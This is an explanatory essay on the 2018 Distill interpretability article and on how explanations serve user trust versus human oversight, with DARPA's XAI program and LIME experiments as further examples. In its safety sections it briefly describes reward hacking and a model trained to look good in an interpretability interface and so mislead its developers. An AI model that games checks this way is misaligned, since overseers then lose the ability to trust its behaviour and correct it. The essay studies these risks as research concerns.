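# "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) between user trust and human oversight

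## Image classifiers and the ways of explaining them in early 2018

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is an article about looking inside neural networks that classify images. Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and five co-authors published it on 6 March 2018 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model arrives at its outputs. By early 2018 researchers had several techniques for this, but mostly studied them one at a time. The article combined three of them (feature visualization, attribution and dimensionality reduction) in interactive displays that let people examine what a network computes between receiving a photograph and naming what is in it.

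Some people want such explanations to decide whether to believe a network's output, and others to decide whether anyone should use the network at all.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet image classification challenge and is described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014). Its list has 1,000 labels, some of them very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The network learned to tell them apart from examples, without hand-written rules. Szegedy and his colleagues ran about 1.2 million labelled images through it and repeatedly made small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Their winning entry averaged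 the outputs of seven copies of the network over 144 crops of each image, and its top five guesses missed the correct label for 6.67% of images. With one copy and one crop, the error rate was 10.07%.

GoogLeNet's input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. These pass through 22 layers of neurons. A neuron is a small formula that multiplies the numbers in one patch of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This output is the neuron's activation. In the first layer, each neuron covers 7 by 7 pixels, enough to detect an edge or a blob of colour. Neurons in later layers use the results of earlier ones, so they depend on larger regions and can detect more complicated patterns. *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* (Olah, 2018), a summary for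 general readers, gives the order as edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects.

An ear can appear anywhere in a photograph, so the network applies the same detector, called a channel, at every position. The article represents a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. In the layer mixed4d, roughly two thirds of the way through the network, the cube measures 14 by 14 by 528. The 528 channels come from four sets of detectors that run in parallel: 112 that cover a single position, 288 that cover a 3 by 3 patch, 64 that cover a 5 by 5 patch, and 64 that follow a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. For one photograph, this layer produces 103,488 activations.

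A single cell of the cube is one neuron, meaning one detector at one position. A column holds the activations of all 528 detectors at one position. A slice for one channel is a 14-by-14 map of where that detector fired.

At the end of the network, GoogLeNet averages each of its last 1,024 channels over all positions and computes from the averages a score $S_c$ for every class $c$. A step known as the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

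$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

If the score for "Labrador retriever" exceeds the score for "beagle" by 2, the Labrador's probability is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the beagle's.

The input and output of this process are easy to read, since they are colours and labelled probabilities, but the hidden layers in between are much harder. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in the Google blog post of the same title announcing the article, observed that asking which neurons fired normally gets an answer like "neuron 538 fired a little bit," which is little help even to an expert. They and their co-authors chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful to humans, though they did not yet know why. They expected the same methods to apply to other networks, but GoogLeNet was a favourable case for demonstrating them.

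### Feature visualization, attribution and dimensionality reduction

Feature visualization is a way of finding out what a neuron or channel detects. It produces an image that makes the chosen unit respond strongly. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on an image $x$, the technique searches for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty on unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this form to draw whole classes, with the class score $S_c$ in place of $a(x)$ and the sum of the squared pixel values as the penalty. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The program typically starts from random noise, calculates for every pixel whether a small increase would raise or lower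 the objective, nudges all the pixels accordingly, and repeats this many times. To visualize a channel, one maximizes its activations at all positions together. Several of GoogLeNet's channels, for example, yield pictures of floppy dog ears.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed why the penalty is needed. Without some constraint, the search produces an image full of fine, nonsensical patterns that the neuron responds to strongly, though nothing like them occurs in real life. Such constraints are called regularization, and not all of them are penalty terms. Some researchers penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A stronger option is to confine the search to images that a second model, trained on real photographs, can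 generate. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

Collecting the photographs that activate a channel most strongly is a useful check. But some things often appear together in photographs, such as dogs with leashes or boats with water, so the examples don't separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. Optimization does this better, because the program adds to the image only what raises the activation.

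A feature visualization describes the network and is the same for every input photograph. Attribution estimates how much each part of the input, or of the network, contributed to a particular output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered portions of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. If the probability of "Labrador retriever" drops sharply when a grey square hides the dog's head, the head was important to that classification.

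A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions that attribution marks as important to a classification. Simonyan and colleagues computed one without covering anything. Suppose the class score were just a weighted sum of the pixels. Then the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but in the close neighbourhood of a given photograph $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The value of the map at row $i$ and column $j$ is therefore

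$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|_{I_0}$$

with $k$ running over red, green and blue. For a photograph of a Labrador on a lawn, one would hope for bright pixels on the dog and dark ones on the grass.

Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge by using their maps to draw boxes around objects. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, but their network had learned from class labels alone, without any information on where the objects were. The maps therefore contain information about location, but they don't show what the network detected there. A bright patch on a dog's head could be due to the ears, the snout or the fur.

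Dimensionality reduction replaces a long list of numbers with a short one that preserves as much of the structure as possible. The method t-SNE, for example, can place thousands of images on a flat map so that images with similar activations land close together. Dimensionality reduction can also shorten the description of a single photograph, as when the article uses matrix factorization to sort a layer's neurons into a few groups that tend to fire together. *Visualizing Representations* (Olah, 2015) had already described techniques for visualizing high-dimensional data as "basic building blocks" for understanding neural networks, and the 2018 article used "building blocks" in its title.

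### From DeepDream to the article

The line of work that led to the article first became famous for its pictures. Alexander Mordvintsev was an engineer in Google's Zurich office, on a team that kept spam and pornography out of search results. The historian of science Arthur I. Miller, in *DeepDream*, dates Mordvintsev's breakthrough to a sleepless night on 18 May 2015. The resulting program runs a photograph through a trained network up to a chosen layer, then alters the photograph to strengthen the activations already present in that layer. In the formula above, $a(x)$ is the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations, which favours those that are already strong, and the search starts from the photograph. If a cloud faintly resembles a bird, each round makes it more birdlike and the bird detectors respond more strongly, until a detailed bird appears in the sky.

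Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google published the results that June in *Inceptionism*. Two weeks later, Mordvintsev and colleagues released the code as DeepDream, and a small art movement grew up around it. Also that June, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, offered open-source tools, including one that visualized the features at every layer of a network.

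*Inceptionism* also generated images of single classes from noise to check whether a network had learned the right features. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. *Inceptionism* suggested that the network's training photographs may never have included a dumbbell without somebody holding it.

DeepDream amplified a whole layer at once. In November 2017, *Feature Visualization* presented images for individual neurons and channels, including every channel in GoogLeNet. One neuron's first visualization contained eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images at once, with an extra term in the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose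 colour and texture resembled dog fur. Other neurons did not fit any single description, including one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

*Feature Visualization* ended by acknowledging that the technique would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself, but called it one of the "fundamental building blocks". Olah and Satyanarayan later said that the 2017 work had shown what neurons detect but not how they connect to what the network does in practice. A neuron that detects floppy ears may fire at a photograph but barely affect the label.

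In 2015 Mordvintsev built prototype interfaces that combined feature visualizations, activations and dimensionality reduction. Early in 2017 Olah generalized these and added attribution, which provided the missing connection to the output. Satyanarayan, then a visiting researcher at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, made most of the final interfaces. The paper's other authors were Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert and Katherine Ye.

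*Distill* suited work of this kind because it was meant for research that relied on interactive diagrams, which conventional journals could not print. Carter and Olah (2017) had announced the journal in *Distill* a year earlier, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and others. It was peer-reviewed and published its reviews. Two of the article's authors had helped start the journal, but an outside researcher, Justin Gilmer, served as acting editor for the article. *Distill* stopped taking submissions in 2021.

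### Users and overseers

Suppose a hospital's classifier examines a patient's chest X-ray and outputs a 92% score for pneumonia. The doctor, as a user of the system, needs to know whether to rely on this output. An explanation helps if it bears on this X-ray. If a saliency map highlights a cloudy patch in the left lung, the doctor can inspect that patch, whereas a map that highlights the collarbone is a reason for doubt. User trust here means the doctor's willingness to rely on the model's output. In 2017, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had begun a program on explainable AI that was largely concerned with people in the doctor's position.

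A reviewer also had to approve the model before it reached the ward. The reviewer had to decide, without a particular patient in mind, whether the hospital should deploy the model, have its developers change it, or reject it. Oversight is the ability of the people responsible for a model to check how it works and act on what they find.

The doctor's question and the reviewer's question can have different answers, so answering the doctor's many times does not settle the reviewer's. Suppose most of the pneumonia patients in the training data were too ill to leave their beds, and the hospital X-rayed them with a portable machine that stamps a small metal marker in the corner of every image. The model has a channel that detects the marker and raises the score for pneumonia. Now suppose the doctor's patient has pneumonia and the X-ray shows the marker. The output is correct, and the doctor does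 well to act on it. But a reviewer who learns of the channel has good grounds to send the model back, since it may fail in any hospital that uses the portable machine for everybody. Conversely, a sound model will sometimes get an odd X-ray wrong, in which case the doctor should overrule it and the reviewer need not do anything.

The 2015 dumbbell example is a real, though harmless, case of the reviewer's problem. The network could well have labeled every photograph of a weightlifter correctly, and a person checking those labels one by one would have found nothing wrong. Mordvintsev and colleagues discovered the fault by examining what the network had learned about the class as a whole, and they suggested that visualization could help correct such training errors.

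One person may do both jobs, and a doctor who keeps a list of the model's mistakes contributes to oversight. But the two jobs require different evidence. The doctor needs an explanation of the current case quickly, in terms that require no knowledge of neural networks. The reviewer can take weeks and consult specialists, but must judge how the model will handle future X-rays.

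## The reasons the article gives for interpretability

The first sentence of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives three reasons for explaining the decisions of neural networks: to build confidence about how they will behave in the real world, to detect bias, and to satisfy scientific curiosity. The first two are closer to the hospital reviewer's concerns than to the doctor's, and a bias usually shows only across many patients. But Olah and his co-authors don't specify whose confidence they mean, and their second sentence is already about interfaces.

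"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" argues mostly for better interfaces. It says that machine learning researchers had developed powerful techniques but neglected how to present them, while specialists in human-computer interaction had designed rich displays that made little use of those techniques. This left people with "impoverished interfaces" such as the saliency map, which covers one class at a time and doesn't let anyone probe a particular point more deeply. The article makes this case in detail and supports it with working alternatives.

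The main text of "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" is a little over 4,000 words long, and about 400 of them concern what interpretability is for. The demonstrations do little to strengthen the case. The running example is a network recognizing a Labrador retriever, and the article reports no case in which an interface revealed a bias or a likely failure in use. The article also doesn't argue for curiosity as a reason, though its authors show curiosity when they wonder why GoogLeNet's neurons are so meaningful and find it interesting when a detector misfires.

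### An argument for judging a model's reasons

About 290 of those 400 words are in a single paragraph, late in the article, about other interfaces people might build. Until then the article has described displays for analysing a network, but here it suggests interfaces for changing one.

A model is trained to improve some quantity, called the objective. Developers usually choose one that is easy to write down, such as agreement with the labels on a set of photographs. But *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that much of what people want from a model is hard to put into a formula. Its extreme example is creating interesting art, and it suggests that milder cases come up more or less whenever humans are involved. A promising way around this is to have people judge what a model does and train it on their judgments, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues did in *Deep Reinforcement Learning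 from Human Preferences* (2017).

People can only object to what they notice during training. Olah and his co-authors describe two kinds of fault that could escape them. A model may discriminate so subtly that an evaluator finds it hard to criticize. Or it may make decisions in a way that has bad consequences only in situations that never come up in training. The pneumonia classifier's reliance on the metal marker would be a fault of the second kind, because an evaluator who saw only X-rays from the original hospital would keep approving its outputs. If an interface showed how the model reached its decisions, the evaluator could give feedback on that as well, and train the model to make the right decisions "for the right reasons."

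This is the only purpose the article supports with an argument whose premises a reader could dispute. The paragraph's two examples, a bias and a real-world failure, also give the opening sentence some belated support. The paragraph includes the objection that if developers train a model to look good in an interface, it may end up misleading them.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" reports no experiment to support any of this, and accordingly uses "could" and "might". The argument also doesn't show that evaluators who would miss a fault in the outputs would find it in an interface. The article says elsewhere that it would take hours of human auditing to understand the many channels that each affect an output slightly, and a subtle bias could easily come from such channels.

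### Trust in the interface

The word "trust" and related forms appear six times in the article, including once in a heading. Each time, they refer to trust in an interface or in the attribution methods behind it. Five of the six are in a section where the authors ask whether neurons have consistent meanings and whether attribution is reliable. That section is nearly 600 words long, twice the length of the paragraph on feedback.

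The users in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" are people working with the interface, and the concern is that a display could lead them to wrong conclusions about the model. They evaluate a model, audit its channels or compare it with other models, and all of them are studying the network or trying to change it. None of them has to decide whether to act on a classification, as a doctor might, and the article doesn't discuss the kind of trust that decision requires.

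Trust in an interface and trust in a model can move in opposite directions. If the doctor fully trusts an interface and learns from it that the classifier relies on the metal marker, the doctor should trust the classifier less. A misleading interface could instead reassure the doctor about a bad model.

Olah had touched on this other kind of trust two years earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned there that even small accidents could cause a "justified loss of trust in automated systems." Their wording implies that people's trust ought to depend on how well the systems work. Nothing in the 2018 article, which has a different subject, conflicts with that.

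"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" first names safety and fairness at the end of its section on trustworthiness, in brackets, as examples of high stakes. It gives these stakes as one reason an interface has to be reliable. The other reason is that feedback on a model's reasons would put the interface in an adversarial setting, where training might reward the model for exploiting the interface's weaknesses.

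"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" mentions oversight only once, in the last sentence of its conclusion. It says that if researchers can build powerful and trustworthy interfaces, interpretability promises to be a powerful tool for "meaningful human oversight" and for building "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems." It doesn't explain who would do the overseeing or what would make it meaningful, and it hasn't used the word "aligned" before. Only the paragraph on feedback gives this promise some support, because correcting a model's reasons would be a form of oversight.

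### The people thanked and the works cited

The acknowledgments contain more about safety than most of the article does. The authors thank Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Dewey, Ajeya Cotra, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano for conversations on "the relationship of interpretability to safety." They list these six separately from the people who commented on the article and from those who helped bring it to a broader audience.

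Dewey was in charge of potential risks from advanced AI at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. Dewey's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) distinguishes the risk that influential actors react badly to advanced AI from the risk of misalignment, meaning that AI systems don't reliably do what people want. The article's last sentence probably uses "aligned" in that sense. Cotra later became a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy with the same focus as Dewey, according to *Ajeya Cotra*, a Schmidt Sciences staff profile. Brown, Amodei and Christiano had co-written the 2017 paper on human preferences, so half of the people thanked for talking about safety had worked on the method that the feedback paragraph proposes to extend. Those conversations seem likely to have influenced the paragraph, though the authors don't credit anyone with the idea.

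Amodei and Christiano had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Olah, and Amodei and Olah contributed equally to it. *Concrete Problems* covers accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems, and proposes five research problems. Understanding what goes on inside a model is not among them. Transparency, Olah's own area of research, gets one line in a list of related topics, alongside privacy and fairness. Olah wrote one of the four works cited for it and co-wrote another.

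By 2018 the two had moved closer together. Three of the five problems have counterparts in the paragraph on feedback:

- Scalable oversight is the problem of keeping a system on course when people can't afford to evaluate it often enough. In the article, evaluators see too little of what the model does.
- A system faces distributional shift when it meets situations unlike its training. A cleaning robot's office habits, for instance, might be dangerous on a factory floor. The article's version is the fault whose consequences never arise in training.
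- Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose, as when the robot covers a mess with something it can't see through. A model that learned to look good in an interface would be doing much the same.

*Concrete Problems*, the first of these, also shows that "oversight" was already a technical term for Olah. There it referred to how people evaluate a system while it is learning. The hospital reviewer's decision to approve or reject a finished model is oversight in a broader sense, and the article's last sentence is too short to show which sense it uses.

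The article's reference list is poor evidence for how much its authors cared about either users or overseers. The 39 works include neither LIME, a popular method from 2016 for explaining single predictions to users, nor anything on DARPA's program on explainable AI. LIME may be absent simply because it treats a model as a black box, while the article is about hidden layers. *Concrete Problems* is missing too, and the paper on human preferences is the nearest the list comes to the safety literature. At least eight of the works are about visual analysis tools or human-computer interaction, as one would expect of a paper on visualization and interfaces.

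### What Google and the press made of it

Olah and Satyanarayan wrote the text of the article and the announcement that Google published the same day. In the announcement, also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, they present the work as an answer to one of the most exciting questions in deep learning, how neural networks do what they do. They compare their technique for labelling neurons with pictures to an MRI scan, and they don't mention bias, safety or oversight. Six days later, Olah also left these topics out of the summary for general readers, where the puzzle is how a network decides whether a dog is a retriever, a beagle or a German shepherd.

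These omissions matter somewhat, because the same two people had just ended an article with a promise about safe and aligned AI and evidently thought they could convey the point of the work without repeating it. But both announcements are short and promote a free software library called Lucid, and a company may prefer not to introduce new research by dwelling on how its models could go wrong. The announcements are better evidence of what Google thought would interest readers than of why the authors did the research.

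MIT Technology Review's *Making sense of neural networks’ febrile dreams* suggested that the visualizations could help reveal why a self-driving car had made a serious error. That would help an investigator after an accident, but not a passenger deciding whether to get in.

The same notice cited an objection from Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research. LeCun had argued in a debate that people should concentrate on how machines behave, and the notice added that humans can't always explain their own decisions either. If good behaviour is enough, there is much less reason to look inside a network, apart from curiosity. The article doesn't address LeCun, but its paragraph on feedback contains a possible answer, which is that a network can behave well in training and still have a fault that only matters elsewhere. Olah gave this answer more directly in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours'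 *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said testing only reaches the cases that are in the datasets or that somebody explicitly thought to test.

### Olah's views in 2019

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), which appeared twenty months after the article, is the fullest statement of how Olah connected interpretability with safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most things people can. Evan Hubinger posted the piece under the username evhub on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. By then, Olah had left Google and led an interpretability team at OpenAI called Clarity.

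Hubinger lists four benefits in what he says is Olah's order of importance. The first is auditing, in which developers search a model for faults before they deploy it. If they find that it has learned something dangerous, they throw it out and try again. The second is deliberate design, in which researchers improve models by understanding why they work instead of by the usual trial and error. Olah compared this to building bridges, since somebody who has only seen people build them by piling up wood may not realize what there is to worry about in a bigger one. The third is feedback on a model's reasoning. The fourth is using a network as a microscope, to learn about the world from what the network has learned.

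Hubinger warned that all of this was his own interpretation. Olah replied in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views." That makes it good evidence for 2019, but the ranking matches the 2018 text badly:

| Benefit, in the 2019 order | Nearest thing in the 2018 article |
|---|---|
| Auditing | "Detecting model bias" in the first sentence, and the remark that auditing every channel would take hours |
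| Deliberate design | A note hoping for principles for designing interpretable models |
| Feedback on reasoning | The 290-word paragraph |
| Microscopes | Scientific curiosity, in the first sentence |

The purpose that "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" argued for comes third in Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's views, and the first, auditing, hardly figured in the article. Olah may have cared most about auditing all along and left it out of a paper about interfaces. A simpler explanation is that his priorities followed his work, since more rigorous and systematic auditing was one of the Clarity team's main research directions when Hubinger was writing.

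Hubinger quotes the article for only one of the four benefits in his account, feedback. For microscopes, he draws on Olah's 2015 essay *Visualizing Representations*. His quotation from the article omits three sentences from the middle of the passage, including the one on discrimination and bias. The shortened version could be about AI safety alone, while the original was also about fairness.

When 80,000 Hours asked Olah in 2021 what was wrong with not understanding neural networks, he raised three concerns that are also in the 2018 article: behaviour in unanticipated situations, reliance on hidden biases, and models that do the right thing for the wrong reasons. He also worried that a model might in some sense be trying to get reward from people when it should be trying to help them. The closest the article comes to this is its remark about models fooling their developers.

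### A safety program or a paper about interfaces

Some of this supports reading the article as a safety program written for a general audience. Olah had already co-written a safety agenda, the authors had discussed safety with people who worked on it, and the one purpose they argued for is a way of making models safer. Their plain wording is consistent with this reading, because Amodei and colleagues had recommended discussing accidents in terms of practical problems with current machine learning. They thought that talk of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative. Someone following that advice would write about bias, feedback and right reasons, much as the 2018 authors did.

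The history of the project suggests instead that the article is interface research that ends by discussing safety. The work grew out of Mordvintsev's 2015 prototypes. The article's contribution statement credits people for interfaces, concepts, writing and code, but nobody for ideas about safety. The conceptual credits are for combining the techniques and for the term "semantic dictionaries." Even Olah, who had been obsessed with what goes on inside networks for nearly seven years, wrote that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism" when the discussion under Hubinger's post turned to whether networks could be understood at all.

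The article as a whole is better described as interface research, but "a safety ending" isn't quite fair to it. The argument about feedback comes well before the end and gives a reason to build a kind of interface that the authors had not yet built. For Olah at least, safety was probably a real motive by 2018, alongside curiosity. There is much less evidence about the other six authors' motives, and Olah's later statements don't establish them. In his reply to Hubinger, he credited many of the ideas to a wider group around *Distill* and added that not everyone in it would agree with him, especially about safety.

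## How explainable AI defined and tested user trust

The doctor's question of whether to rely on a particular output was central to a research program that DARPA had announced about a year and a half before the article appeared. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the target user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions and therefore needs to understand the reasons for them. DARPA wanted such users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

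DARPA's goal was for users to trust a system "appropriately", meaning that their trust matches its reliability, so that they rely on it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. An explanation can therefore succeed by making people trust a system less. If DARPA had asked only for more trust, a team could have met the goal with persuasive explanations of a bad model.

DARPA gave two examples of users. An intelligence analyst gets recommendations from an algorithm that often raises false alarms, and must decide which to pursue. A test operator tries out a new autonomous system to determine how and when to use it in future missions, where conditions may differ from those it was designed for. The analyst is in much the same position as the doctor. The test operator is closer to the hospital's reviewer, because the operator has to judge how the system will behave later.

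DARPA thought that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain, while easily explained ones such as decision trees were less accurate. It suggested three strategies for getting more of both:

- Deep explanation means changing a neural network or its training so that it learns features people can understand, or training a second network to explain the first one's decisions in words. DARPA cited Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of network layers as a small step in this direction.
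- Interpretable models are readable from the outset. A Bayesian rule list, for example, makes its predictions with a short series of if-then rules.
- Model induction treats any existing model as a black box and infers a simpler, approximate model from its inputs and outputs. DARPA's example was LIME, which had come out that February.

The article is closest to deep explanation, though it improved the display and left GoogLeNet unchanged. DARPA also allowed for this approach, noting that a well-designed interface might make existing models more explainable.

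### From an explanation to appropriate trust

The program began in May 2017. Eleven teams developed explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) described how the evaluators expected an explanation to work.

The user receives an output with an explanation. The explanation changes the user's mental model, their idea of how the system works and where it fails. A more accurate mental model should help the user perform the task better. The user also starts to trust or mistrust the system. This initial trust or mistrust may be misplaced, but it should give way to appropriate trust as the user's understanding improves, and the user should then use the system appropriately.

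Any of these steps can fail. The doctor might like a saliency map and learn nothing from it, or learn a good deal about the classifier and diagnose no better than before. The evaluation framework accordingly had separate measures for separate steps:

| Measure | What it covered |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Whether users rated the explanation as clear and useful |
| Mental model | Whether users understood single decisions and the model as a whole, knew its strengths and weaknesses, and could predict what it would do |
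| Task performance | Whether users made better decisions with the explanation |
| Trust | Whether users knew when to rely on the system and when not to |
| Correctability ("extra credit") | Whether users could identify and correct the system's errors |

DARPA had good reason to make the last one optional. In 2016 it had called correcting mistakes the most sophisticated capability on its list and said it was beyond most machine learning techniques of the time. A trace of this difficulty appears in program manager David Gunning's slides from the next year, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017). They listed six questions a user might have for an AI system and six things the user would be able to say once the program had succeeded. "When can I trust you?" became "I know when to trust you." But "How do I correct an error?" became "I know why you erred," which covers understanding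 an error but not correcting it.

The teams ran their experiments under four conditions. In the first, people performed a task with the new system but saw no explanations. In the second, the system explained everything it recommended or did. In the third, it gave explanations with some features removed. In the fourth, a control group used a state-of-the-art system that couldn't explain itself. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates their effect, and the partial explanations help show which features produce it. The control group is included because making a model explainable might also make it less accurate, which could leave its users worse off than people with an ordinary model even if the explanations help.

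Gunning and Aha acknowledged that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but they insisted on experiments with people because an explanation is only as effective as the help it gives its users. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues observed in 2020 that researchers rarely measured how well people and AI performed together on actual decisions. Researchers more often asked people to predict the AI's output from its explanation, or to rate the explanation. DARPA's framework includes both of these measures alongside task performance.

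One team, led by SRI International, reported early on that explanations substantially improved its users' performance. Another, led by Charles River Analytics, had more difficulty. It explained AI agents by adding or removing concepts, recording how the agent's behaviour changed, and turning the results into a causal narrative. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) reported that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. The causal models yielded rich explanations, but it wasn't always clear how to present them, and each had to be closely tailored to its scenario. People also formed bad mental models of the agents, a failure that comes before performance and trust in DARPA's chain.

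The program ended in 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective, summarized its goal as enabling end users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. This summary leaves out the word "appropriately", perhaps only for brevity. The omission is unfortunate because an explanation that increased trust in every case would satisfy the shorter version.

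### LIME and the snow behind the wolves

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented LIME, the method DARPA had cited for model induction, as a way to assess trust. They distinguished between trusting a prediction enough to act on it, which a doctor has to decide, and trusting a model to behave reasonably after deployment, which a reviewer has to decide.

Suppose a network labels a photograph "wolf". LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy and records the probability of "wolf". It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight per patch, and gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. A patch with a large positive weight pushed the network toward "wolf", and LIME shows the user a handful of these patches.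 In symbols, the explanation of an input $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the network, $G$ is a family of simple models, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated ones. For images, the penalty just limits how many patches the explanation may use. The other term measures how badly $g$ imitates the network in the neighbourhood of $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

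Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches the copy still has, and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger the closer the copy is to the original. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps also approximate a network by a weighted sum near one photograph, but computing them requires the network's derivatives, whereas LIME only requires running the network.

If the network behaves in a complicated way even close to $x$, no weighted sum will approximate it well, and the explanation will be poor. Some predictions also can't be explained by pointing to patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

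To test whether explanations expose a bad model, researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier used features from an early layer of Google's Inception network, the family that GoogLeNet belongs to. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

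The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, which were all right except for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

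| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is good evidence that LIME helped the students find the fault, although some might have noticed the snow on a second look. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. It was appropriate for this classifier, but the students never judged a good one, and explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same fall. The experiment also provides little evidence about DARPA's end user, because Ribeiro and colleagues asked the reviewer's question and chose students with training, since the task required some familiarity with misleading correlations.

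In another of their experiments, crowd workers without expertise in machine learning chose between a better and a worse model. Both classifiers sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". On held-out posts from the same collection, the original classifier scored 94.0%, and a version trained on cleaned-up data scored 88.6%. But the original relied on accidental patterns in the collection. The word "Posting", for instance, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages the researchers had gathered separately about the two subjects, the original scored only 57.3%, against 69.0% for the cleaned version. Workers who compared explanations from both classifiers were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages, even though the original had scored higher on the posts.

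Other crowd workers improved the original classifier by marking words it should ignore. Three rounds of this took just under 11 minutes on average, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages. DARPA would soon give extra credit for this kind of correction. The task was easier because the features were ordinary words. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but a channel inside an image network has no label.

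### Explanations and over-reliance

The students in the husky experiment said whether they trusted a model. Later experiments mostly measured what people did with a model's advice, which is a better test of user trust in DARPA's sense. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles in which people classified things with or without help. AI advice with explanations improved people's accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with AI advice alone. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the latter difference was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So nearly all of the benefit seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

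This finding was not new in 2026. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* had reported in 2021 that AI predictions tended to make people more accurate, but it found no conclusive evidence that explanations added anything. People were somewhat able to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, and explanations did not significantly change that. Haag also compared types of explanation, such as highlighting important features and showing similar examples, and found no significant differences between them. Results varied a fair amount between studies, so an average effect near zero is compatible with explanations helping in some settings and doing harm in others.

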